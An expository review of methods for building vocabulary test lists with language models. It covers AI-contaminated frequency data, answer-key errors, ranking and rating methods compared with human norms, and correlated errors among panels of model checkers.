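Speer's data describe language up to about 2021, and Speer does not expect to update them, mainly because language models have filled the web with text. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," Speer wrote in a statement that Tesio reposted as *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. According to the statement, ChatGPT used "delve" so heavily that the word's overall frequency rose tenfold, which is one point on the Zipf scale.

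Speer also no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI, and some of the data had become expensive. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports that Twitter ended free access to its data in February 2023 and Reddit began restricting access that April.

Newer measurements support the concern about the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined more than five million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, with the share growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages overall and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's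 release. Part of the gap between 24% and 10% is probably because Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' errors.

For most words, the effect on frequency is much smaller than these shares suggest. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases that models favour, such as "interplay" and "testament". On pages published since ChatGPT's release, their combined use rose from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, an increase of only 0.34 on the Zipf scale. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) likewise found that models have changed the frequency of certain words in scientific papers but have had little effect on the rest of the vocabulary. Some plain words, such as "good" and "happen", became less common. The changes were largest in computer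 science and almost absent in mathematics.

Large errors from machine-written text will mostly make words look too common. Suppose models wrote a quarter of the words in a collection. If they never used a certain rare word, its Zipf frequency would fall by only 0.12, because people's use of it in the other three quarters would not change. If they used it ten times as often as people do, its Zipf frequency would rise by 0.51. Chance also affects rare words more. A word with a Zipf frequency of 2.34 occurs about 220 times in a billion-word collection, so a few hundred machine-written pages that repeat it could double its count.

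Older counts avoid this problem but miss new vocabulary. A word that people only began using in 2023 has a frequency of zero in wordfreq, however common it is now. For such words, a researcher could count occurrences on university and government websites, where Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on only about 1% of pages. But these sites contain a lot of academic and official language, so everyday words may look rarer than they are.

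### Which rare words, and how rare for each model

The checks by Singh and colleagues show that their words are real and rare, but not that they represent rare English vocabulary as a whole. Gemini chose the words, and the examples in the paper are mostly literary. The rare words in *FreqBLiMP* are probably more representative because they come mainly from Open English WordNet, a newer version of the database. A program drew at random from the words that fit each sentence and fell within a set frequency range. The rarest range alone, from 1.2 to 2.2, supplied 15,111 different words, including "enterprisers" and "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun). A model that defines 84% of Gemini's 429 words might do much worse on a random sample of this kind.

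A drawback of random selection is that people may not know the words either. Three native speakers judged 720 of the sentence pairs in *FreqBLiMP*. For the sentence types where models struggled with rare words, the speakers could not decide in 15.6% of cases with common words and 32.5% of cases with words from the rarest range. In over half of the undecided cases with the rarest words, they said they didn't know a word. At least two of the three speakers agreed with the answer key for 82.4% of all 720 pairs. Reviewers of such a list need a dictionary and perhaps more time for each item.

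A word may also be rarer for one model than for another, because each model learned from its own collection of text. Zipf frequencies come from a general collection and don't capture these differences. *FreqBLiMP* grouped sentences by word frequency and found that the rank correlation between frequency and the probability a model gave the sentences was about .98 or higher in every base model. Outside frequencies therefore work well for groups of words, though a particular word could still be common in one model's training text and almost absent from another's.

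*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James et al., 2025) avoided this uncertainty by taking words directly from the tested models' training text. It used two small collections, of 10 million and 100 million words, and grouped the words by how often they occurred, from once to more than 512 times. A larger model, Llama 3.1-405B, wrote sentences with these words. Swapping two words of similar frequency then produced wrong sentences, such as "The boat is sleeping on the mat."

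Algayres and colleagues also checked whether the training text contained enough information to learn each word. They took a sentence from that text and replaced the word with the invented "blick", as in "The blick slept peacefully on the windowsill." Llama then chose which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept an item only if Llama answered four such questions correctly, covering both words in the pair and both orders of the answers. This check requires the sentences a particular model was trained on, which general frequency data don't include.

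The 16 tested models differed much more on rare words than on frequent ones, so the choice of rare words can strongly affect a comparison. Even an exact count of how often a model had seen a word didn't fully predict how well it knew the word. Models trained on the larger collection did better than those trained on the smaller one with words both had seen equally often.

Developers rarely publish their training text, so most benchmark makers can't use this method. A ranking of different models on the 429 words could therefore partly reflect how often the words appeared in each model's training text. Comparing a model with its own compressed versions avoids this problem.

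### Errors in the answer key

A test item includes both a word and its accepted answers, so a poor answer key can do as much damage as poorly chosen words. Singh and colleagues went through three versions of their scoring. The ranges below cover models before compression.

| Version | What counted as correct | Share of definitions scored correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | One synonym, in exactly the listed form | 0.19–0.46 |
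| Second | The same synonym, with any ending | 0.27–0.56 |
| Third | Any of about seven synonyms or phrases, with any ending | 0.62–0.94 |

The first version of the answer key accepted "exhausted" but not "exhaustion". The second fixed this but still rejected correct definitions that used a different synonym. Claude Fable 5 expanded the key for the third version, which accepts "soothe", "ease", "relieve", "reduce", "alleviate" and "lessen" for "allay". The words and the task were the same in all three versions, but under the second, even the best model appeared able to define little more than half the words.

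Singh and colleagues noticed the problem because some results were implausible. Under the first version of the key, two models seemed to get better at defining common words as compression increased. Under the second, most models could include over 90% of the rare words in a sentence but apparently could define fewer than 57% of them. Revising a key after seeing results is risky because researchers may stop once the scores look right, but the main finding for small models held under all three versions. For seven of the eight models, the losses were larger under the first version than under the third.

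To measure the remaining errors, two judge models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4, graded all 98,409 definitions in the study. They received only the word and the definition, in shuffled order. Scores from the final key were on average 10.1 percentage points lower than gpt-oss-20b's and 11.5 points lower than Gemma 4's. The key was much more reliable for measuring the effect of compression, as its estimates of the loss differed from gpt-oss-20b's by an average of 2.5 points.

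The kind of error also changed with compression. Among the small models' rejected definitions, the share that gpt-oss-20b labelled correct fell from 63.7% before compression to 25.6% at the heaviest level. The share of accepted definitions that it labelled wrong rose from 4.6% to 21.3%. A wrong definition can pass if it contains a listed word. For example, the invented definition "To allay is to reduce a sauce by boiling it" would count as correct because it contains "reduce". An error rate measured only on strong models would therefore be misleading for weak ones.

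The two judges agreed on 96.2% of the definitions, although models can make the same mistakes. One researcher also judged 65 definitions, using three online dictionaries and without seeing the scores, and agreed with each judge on 62. In a separate check, all 20 randomly chosen entries in the key were acceptable, but with so small a sample, the rest could still contain a fair number of errors.

A more basic limitation of that last check is that it could only show whether the listed synonyms were right, while the judges' results suggest that the key's main fault was missing synonyms. Reading a sample of rejected definitions would be a better way to find them. The sample should come from several models, ideally ones that won't be tested, because adding one tested model's wording to the key would give that model an advantage.

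Singh and colleagues gave the three main jobs to models from different developers, but Google supplied both the proposer and the second judge. Before compression, the three Google models tested defined 89% to 91% of the words, about the same as other companies' models of similar size, so there is no obvious sign that Google's models had an advantage.

Anthropic's Claude models helped write the scoring program as well as the key. This could not have favoured Anthropic's own models, because none were tested. But the program and the key could have shared a mistake, so the separate grading by OpenAI's and Google's models is more valuable.

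## Ranking and rating the candidates

Even after the dictionary and frequency checks, a list is often too long for an expert to read. Görge and colleagues, for example, used a frequency ranking to cut GPT-4.1's gender terms to a manageable number before their reviewer saw them. Rankings also help sort a list into easy, medium and hard words.

The order of the candidates can depend heavily on the property used to rank them, such as how common a word is, how familiar people find it or how well it fits the inclusion rules.

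### Ways to rank a list

| Method | What it measures | Requests to a model for 1,000 words | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus frequency | How often a spelling occurs in a text collection | None | Combines all meanings of a word |
| Generation order | How readily a model produces a word | None | Poor guide to how common a word is |
| One rating per word | A model's estimate of a property | 1,000 | Depends on the scale, and many words tie |
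| Every possible pair | Which of two words has more of the property | 499,500 | Cost |
| Best and worst of four | A word's position relative to others | 2,000, if each word appears in eight sets | Scores are only comparable within the list |
| Whole list at once | A complete order | 1 for each arrangement of the list | Depends on the order in which words are shown |

Ranking candidates by frequency takes very little work, but it failed for religion, where "community" ranked above "protestant". Frequency also depends on which texts are counted. *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (2025) uses film subtitles because earlier research found that word frequencies in subtitles predict people's performance in word-recognition tests better than those in books and newspapers. For German, *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated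 Estimates* reports that familiarity ratings from a specially trained GPT model generally predicted such performance slightly better than frequency did.

Ranking words by the order in which a model generates them also takes no extra work, but it only works if the model produces the most suitable words first. The closest evidence is about how often models produce a word, not how early. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) had models imitate 106 people who had each named words beginning with F. The number of people who named a word correlated with its frequency in subtitles at 0.55. The correlation was 0.35 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.25 to 0.31 for GPT-5.2 and 0.03 for GPT-4o, so a word that a model produces often is not necessarily a common one. The people also produced 476 different words, compared with at most 158 for GPT-5.2 and 73 for Gemini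 3 Pro.

Numerical ratings can cover properties that can't be measured by counting, and they are cheap. In their norming guide, Conde and colleagues put the cost of familiarity ratings for 100,000 English words at $2.19 with GPT-4o-mini and $35 with GPT-4o, at 2025 prices.

One problem with whole-number ratings is that they produce ties. If a model rates 1,000 words from 1 to 7, at least 143 of them must share the same rating. Some providers show the probability of each possible answer, so the ratings can be averaged, weighted by probability, to give a finer score. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the weighted average is 4.3. In the guide's test, using this average raised the correlation with human familiarity ratings by up to 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini and by about 0.30 for Llama 3.1-8B.

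The choice of rating scale also affects the scores. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, to rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as using −2 to +2 instead of 1 to 5, moved the scores by about a tenth of the scale on average. When the researchers divided the scale into low, middle and high, such a change also moved about 20% of texts into a different category. Detailed scoring instructions did not help.

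These were texts, and single words might behave differently. If every score moves by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed cut-off, such as "keep words rated above 5", could select quite different words on another scale. A project should therefore use one scale throughout.

Comparisons avoid the need for a scale. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several words, usually four, and picks the ones with the most and the least of some property. If A is the most familiar of four words and D the least, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. As *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) points out, one such choice settles five of the six possible pairs. Each word's score is then:

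$$s = \frac{\text{times chosen as most} - \text{times chosen as least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A word shown eight times, chosen five times as the most familiar and once as the least, would score (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 such comparisons to rank sentences by how strongly they praised someone, because earlier work had found the method more consistent than direct ratings. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Baby Bear* that the method's advantage is in small samples. They developed a version with repeated rounds that ranked items reliably but was too expensive for large sets. For a list of several thousand words, it may be best to rate each word individually and compare only those near the cut-off.

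### The effect of the order in which words are shown

Asking a model to sort the whole list takes only one request, but the result can depend on the list's initial order. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 rank lists of musical products for a customer. The correct product was placed first, tenth or twentieth, and the others were left unchanged. The model ranked the correct product noticeably higher when it came first.

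Training on shuffled lists doesn't fully solve this. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) found that models trained this way still ranked search results worse when the relevant ones did not come first. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) adds that a model can get better at picking relevant items without becoming more consistent across different orderings of the same list.

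None of these studies ranked words, but ranking an alphabetical list could have the same problem and favour words beginning with A. Rating each word in a separate request avoids this. Otherwise, researchers can shuffle the list several times and average the ranks. Pairs and sets of four need shuffling too.

Ratings can also influence one another when a single request contains many words. The norming guide suggests rating the list twice in different orders. A correlation below 0.96 between the two runs suggests that the order matters, or that the words are too similar for the ratings to separate them. Conde and colleagues found that models sometimes skip a word, which can shift every later rating onto the wrong word. Asking the model to return each word with its rating makes skipped words easy to spot.

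### Ranking words and producing them

In *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs* (March 2025), the linguist Mark Davies compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with two large text collections. The Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) has one billion words from several genres, and iWeb has 14 billion words from web pages.

Both models were good at ranking words they were given. Davies gave them five sets of five adjectives, such as "similar", "silent", "sticky", "strenuous" and "scanty", with each set in alphabetical order. When a set was arranged from most to least frequent, each adjective was at least twice as far down the COCA frequency list as the one before. GPT-4o put all five sets in the right order, and Gemini swapped only one pair.

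A harder test used 25 adjectives, five from each of five levels (around ranks 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000). GPT-4o was off by 0.72 levels on average and Gemini by 1.04. Random placement would be off by 1.6, so both models did better than chance, though Gemini only modestly. GPT-4o's worst error was "constituent", which it placed at 10,000 instead of 40,000, probably because the noun is much more common than the adjective.

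The models did less well when they had to produce the words. Davies asked for the 20 most common words that begin with "spri", contain "break" or end in "istic". About a third to a half of the answers were not among the top 20 in either collection. Many were real but less common words, such as "sprightly". Others did not fit the pattern. For example, Gemini gave "fantastic" as a word ending in "istic" and kept offering it after Davies pointed out the mistake.

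In the last test, Davies asked for five adjectives near each of five ranks. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

| Requested rank | Average actual rank, GPT-4o | Average actual rank, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,852 | 9,004 |
| 20,000 | 9,255 | 8,725 |
| 30,000 | 12,623 | 20,173 |
| 40,000 | 16,371 | 16,513 |
| 50,000 | 12,715 | 23,018 |

All 25 of GPT-4o's words and 22 of Gemini's were more common than requested. For rank 50,000, GPT-4o suggested "volatile", which ranks 7,828th. A researcher who relied on these models for very rare words would have got a much easier list than intended.

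Ranking is better done as a separate step, because a researcher can then ask for many candidates without relying on the model to hit a particular difficulty. For plain frequency in English, a word count is free and more accurate than a model. A model's rating is more useful where counts fail, for example when only one meaning of a word is relevant.

Both models are now old, and each test used few words. Newer models may be better at producing rare words. All 429 words that Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed to Singh and colleagues were below the everyday range, although that is an easier target than a specific rank. Anyone who repeats the tests should choose new words, because Davies expects later models to have the published results in their training data.

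### How closely model ratings match human ones

How well ratings work depends heavily on the property being rated. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from eight models with two sets of human word norms. One set, the Glasgow norms, covers 5,553 words and includes familiarity, concreteness, imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind), valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how exciting it is). The models generally matched people fairly well on these five properties, but did worse on two others in the same set, gender association and dominance (how much a word suggests being in control). Trott had earlier found a similar gap with GPT-4, whose ratings correlated with human ones at 0.81 for concreteness but only 0.39 for dominance.

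The models matched people's ratings much less closely on the Lancaster norms, which measure how strongly people experience something through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. On a scale from 0 to 5, people gave "lemon" 4.45 for taste. GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's small Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01. Even the ratings from GPT-4o, the best model overall, correlated only weakly with people's across the full list. Models that can process images did no better on the ratings for sight.

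Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this. *Sensorimotor distance* reports a reliability of 0.85 to 0.96 for the Lancaster ratings, where 1 would mean no random error. Extra training may help. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a recent study substantially improved models' sensory ratings by training them on part of the Lancaster data.

Familiarity is probably the most useful of these properties for choosing test words. Green and colleagues report that GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated with various sets of human ratings at 0.72 to 0.87, about as well as the human sets correlated with one another. But this result may not hold for other properties. For memorability, *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found no correlation between human data and the ratings of models without extra training.

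### Rating habits and real differences between models

Two models can give a word different ratings for several reasons, and only some of them affect the ranking. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these using 74.9 million ratings from ten models with downloadable weights. The ratings covered more than 100,000 words and 14 sets of norms. They treated each rating as a sum:

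$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is how far word $i$ is rated above or below it across models, and $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s general tendency to rate words high or low. The term $\iota_{ij}$ is model $j$'s deviation specific to word $i$, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise that varies between attempts.

Suppose the average gender rating is 4 on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), and the models together rate "carpenter" 1.2 points higher. One model generally rates words 0.3 points too high, but rates "carpenter" 0.5 points lower than that pattern predicts. Its rating for "carpenter" will then be 4 + 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 5.0, plus or minus noise.

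A model's general tendency to rate high or low doesn't affect its ranking, because it shifts every word equally, but it causes problems if one model rates half of the list and another rates the rest. Averaging several ratings reduces noise. Averaging five ratings raised the correlation with human norms by 0.032 compared with a single rating at the model's most predictable setting, and helped for all ten models.

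A model's deviations on particular words are harder to deal with because they change the order of the words and don't average out. They made up 16.9% of the variation overall, ranging from 4.8% for valence to 34.0% for gender association. Choosing a different model would therefore change a ranking by gender association much more than one by valence. The average correlation with human norms was only 0.48 to 0.67, depending on the model, so the good results for GPT-4o may not carry over to other models.

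### Informal words in Estonian

Some lists need categories instead of numbers. In *The role of subjectivity in lexicography*, Risberg, Aedmaa and colleagues tested whether models could help decide which Estonian words a dictionary should label informal. They used 1,330 words that already had this label for at least one meaning. Three experts judged each word without seeing the others' answers, and the majority decided.

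| Source of the answers | Match on all 1,330 words | Match where all three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 75.9% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 49.9% | 50.3% |

Risberg and colleagues compare these results with 33.3%, the score from guessing among three possible answers. This baseline is too low because the experts called 937 of the words informal, so a program that always answered "informal" would have scored 70.5%. GPT-5 scored about two points above that, and the best model about five points above it.

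Disagreement among the experts also limited how well a model could do, since all three agreed on only 589 words. On average, a single expert matched the majority 81.4% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because each expert's own vote counted towards the majority. The models were closer to a single expert than the raw percentages suggest, but much of their apparent success came from the high share of informal words.

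Four of the models answered the same questions again months later and gave the same answer at least 97% of the time, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In early tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 justified its answers by citing the institute's own dictionaries, whose labels the researchers were trying to check. They then told the models not to use dictionaries, but could not rule out that the training data still influenced the answers.

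### Whether models have memorised the norms

Published word norms raise a similar problem, because a model may have seen the human ratings in training and repeat them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models had memorised widely used personality and values questionnaires, and that larger models tended to memorise more. These questionnaires are not word norms, but many word norms are just as easy to find online.

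Memorised ratings do little harm for words that already have human ratings, since a researcher could use the originals. But they can make a model look accurate on those words even if it does badly on the rest of the list.

The norming guide describes several ways to test whether a model saw the norms during training. If a developer has published a model's training data, researchers can search it for the norms. They can also use ratings that appeared after the model's training ended, although they can't always verify that date. Programs that try to detect memorised text work on closed models too, but they can miss cases.

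Comparing a model's estimates with new human ratings is the strongest test of whether it copied published ones. The guide describes a study of English valence and arousal that collected new ratings for 100 words per property, from about 20 people each. The model's estimates correlated with these ratings at above 0.9, which copying could not explain. The poor results on the Lancaster norms also count against simple copying, because the models failed to reproduce those ratings even though they were public for nearly 40,000 words.

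### Checking a sample before rating the rest

For a word list, the procedure that Conde and colleagues recommend comes down to five steps:

1. Collect human ratings for a sample of the candidates.
2. Use part of the sample to choose a model and a prompt.
3. Compare the model's ratings with the human ones on the other part.
4. If the match is poor, train the model further on human ratings and test it on words it hasn't seen.
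5. Rate the remaining candidates with the same model, prompt and scale.

The sample should come from the candidate list, because a model that can tell "fridge" from "theology" may still be unable to rank two rare words. An early version of the guide recommended human ratings for several thousand words, but the later version recommends at least several hundred. It estimates that people give about 1,000 ratings an hour and that 10 to 15 raters are usually enough. At that rate, having 15 people rate 500 words would take seven and a half hours of work in total.

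Some properties need more raters because people disagree about them. If a first group reaches a reliability of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the factor by which the group must grow to reach 0.8:

$$k = \frac{0.8\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-0.8)}$$

With 12 raters and a reliability of 0.6, $k$ is 2.67, so the study needs 32 raters. The early version of the guide gives 1.6 because of an arithmetic error. Using that value, the study would have about 20 raters and a reliability of only about 0.71.

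The reliability of the human ratings also limits how well a model can correlate with them. If reliability is 0.8, even a perfect model can't be expected to exceed a correlation of about 0.89, the square root of 0.8. A single correlation can also hide errors at the cut-off, so it helps to count how many sample words the model would wrongly keep or drop.

If the model rates every word too high by about the same amount, subtracting a constant corrects the ratings but doesn't change the ranking. Correcting the ranking requires a better prompt, another model or further training (fine-tuning). In the guide's example, GPT-4o-mini's familiarity ratings before fine-tuning correlated with two sets of human ratings at about 0.8, which was similar to the correlation between the two human sets. After fine-tuning on 1,500 words, the correlation on 1,045 other words was about 0.9.

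Some of that gain came from learning the habits of a particular group of raters. Training on one set of ratings improved the match with that set by about 0.10, but with the other set by only 0.03 or 0.04. Training on the average of both sets gave the best balance.

Fine-tuning can also pass on the limits of the human data. One Spanish study of the age at which people learn words put every word learned after age 11 into a single category. A model trained on those ratings gave all late-learned words an age of 10 or 11. The model would be useless for ranking the hard words in a vocabulary test, even if its overall correlation with the human ratings was high.

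## Having models check one another

A ranking shortens a list, but some of the remaining words still break the inclusion rules. Before an expert reads the list, researchers can ask other models to find these words. Each model receives a word and the rules, then accepts or rejects the word without seeing the other models' answers. Nearly all the research on such checks uses questions, claims or longer texts. The same arithmetic applies to single words, but the error rates may differ.

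### Vetoes, votes and referrals

In the simplest design, one model proposes words and a second can veto them. With more checkers, researchers need a rule for combining the answers, and that rule affects how many bad words get in and how many good ones are rejected.

In a made-up example, suppose a list has 800 good words and 200 bad ones. Each checker wrongly accepts 10% of the bad words and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, and the checkers' errors are unrelated. Suppose also that the expert is always right.

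| Rule | Bad words accepted | Good words lost | Words the expert reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Two checkers, either can veto | 2 | 152 | 0 |
| Two checkers, either can admit | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Three checkers, majority decides | 6 | 22 | 0 |
| Two checkers, expert decides when they disagree | 2 | 8 | 180 |

A veto works well for a list used for counting terms, where a single frequent bad word can reverse a result. It works poorly for a list that should be complete, because it discards almost a fifth of the good words. Sending disagreements to an expert keeps few bad words and discards few good ones, but the expert has to read 180 words.

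Projects can also combine these rules. For *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) needed a list of the kinds of factual error that occur in reviews of scientific papers. Three models each drafted a list. The researchers started from one draft and kept an entry only if another model had produced one with a similar meaning. Finding the remaining duplicates by hand would have required comparing about 86,800 pairs of entries. Instead, several models judged the pairs, and human experts checked only the 434 that the models agreed overlapped. At 30 seconds a pair, that would cut the experts' work from about 720 hours to less than four. The final list had 265 entries.

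The experts never saw the pairs that the models had dismissed, so some duplicates may have remained, though a few do little harm. The earlier filter would be riskier for a word list because it would delete rare words that only one model proposed.

### How often two checkers accept the same bad word

The figures in the table assume that the models' errors are unrelated, which is rarely true of language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls it "false agreement" when two models accept the same false claim. How often this happens depends on how often each model is wrong and how strongly their errors are correlated.

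For each bad word, let $E_1$ be 1 if the first checker accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E_2$ be the same for the second checker. The averages of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the errors were unrelated, both checkers would accept a share $p_1p_2$ of the bad words. The covariance is the amount by which the true share exceeds this product:

$$\text{Cov}(E_1,E_2) = P(\text{both accept}) - p_1p_2$$

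The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no quantity with rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rearranging gives:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checkers each accept 10% of bad words and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 3.7% of the bad words, compared with 1% if their errors were uncorrelated. The standard deviation of each checker's errors is also 0.3, so the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.037. Out of 200 bad words, about 7 would pass both checks instead of 2.

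If the checkers' errors on good words have the same correlation and an expert settles the disagreements, the project loses 30 good words instead of 8. The expert also reads only 126 words instead of 180, because the checkers disagree less often. The list is worse, but the higher agreement and lighter workload would look like an improvement to the researchers.

Making checkers more accurate usually helps more than making them more varied. Halving both error rates in this example would reduce the 7 bad words to about 3, while halving the correlation would reduce them to about 5. The error rates alone don't determine how many bad words get past both checkers. If one checker accepts 10% of bad words and the other accepts 5%, both might accept anywhere from none to 5% of them, and they would both accept 0.5% if their errors were unrelated.

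The share of bad words left after checking also depends on how many of the original candidates were bad. With 200 bad words in 1,000, the two correlated checkers leave a list in which about 1% of the words are bad. Görge and colleagues' reviewer rejected 56% of the gender pairs. At that rate, 560 of 1,000 candidates would be bad, and the same two checkers would leave a list with about 5% bad words. An error rate measured on a list with few bad candidates will therefore be too low for a list with many.

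Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement in 15 models with downloadable weights, which judged true and false claims from five datasets. On average, a pair of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Much of this came from a tendency to answer yes. Correcting for that tendency lowered the figure to 13.3%. Independent errors would have produced 9.3 percentage points of that, and the correlation between the models' errors added the other 4.0. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so current models that reason would probably make fewer errors. The tendency to answer yes is still worth testing for, because most checker prompts ask whether a word belongs on the list.

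The researchers also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the models' internal activity instead of their answers. This lowered false agreement to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. On average, a second probe disagreed with only about 40% of the better probe's errors, so the rest would have gone unnoticed.

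### Checking for contradictions

The formula requires a set of words that the researchers already know to be bad. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without one. They give the models each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, which researchers can detect without knowing which claim is true.

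For a word list, the claims could be "'Manager' refers only to men" and "'Manager' does not refer only to men". A checker that accepts both contradicts itself. But a checker that treats "manager" as a male term will accept the first claim and reject the second. The researchers call this a flip, and it looks like a correct answer because the two judgments are consistent with each other.

In the paper's worked example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds 6 shared errors and misses 4. In the experiments, the check found between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset, after the correction for saying yes too often.

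The number of contradictions is only a lower bound on the number of errors, and it is least informative for the most consistent models, whose errors are nearly all flips. A high count shows that the checkers or the prompt need work, but a low count is only weak evidence that they are reliable. The two claims must also be incompatible. "'Monk' can refer to a Buddhist" and "'Monk' can refer to a Christian" are both true, so a checker that accepts both is not wrong.

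### What a panel's votes are worth

If two checkers share too many errors, a natural response is to add more. How much this helps depends on their average correlation, $\bar{\rho}$. Suppose the errors of $k$ checkers all have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. Their average then has a variance of $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\bar{\rho})/k$. The average of $n$ independent checkers would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

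$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

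The next table shows what the formula gives for other panels.

| Checkers | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At Kohli's correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, and five models provide 90% of what nine do. People made more varied errors, and by a rough estimate ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

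The nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, so ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagree, don't fully explain the result. New wording or a different order of the answer options made almost no difference. When the models had to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

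Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) also compared a panel with its best member in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where they gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
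| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | – |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the panels, because researchers can identify the best model only if they already have correct answers for some items. On the first set of sentence pairs, the individual models averaged 67.5%, so voting was clearly better than picking one at random. But anyone who can test the models on a labelled sample will usually do at least as well by using the strongest one. Giving the more accurate models more weight barely helped. The best of the reliable methods closed only 11% of the gap between the actual vote and independent voting.

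No method that takes a vote among models can be right about an item that all the models get wrong. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often this happens. Suppose three checkers each accept 10% of 200 bad words, and each pair has 3.7% in common, which makes every pairwise correlation 0.3. If all three share the same words, a majority vote accepts about 7 bad words. If each pair shares different words, the vote accepts about 22, more than the 20 a single checker would accept.

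In Chen's largest test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate expected from pairwise correlations was a little over 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model, and that the gains came from combining models that failed on different questions, not from using more models.

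Majority voting can also discard right answers. In the Colombian panel, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. On about one question in seven, at least one model was right but was outvoted. An expert who sees the minority answers can check whether one of them is right.

### Whether models from different companies make different mistakes

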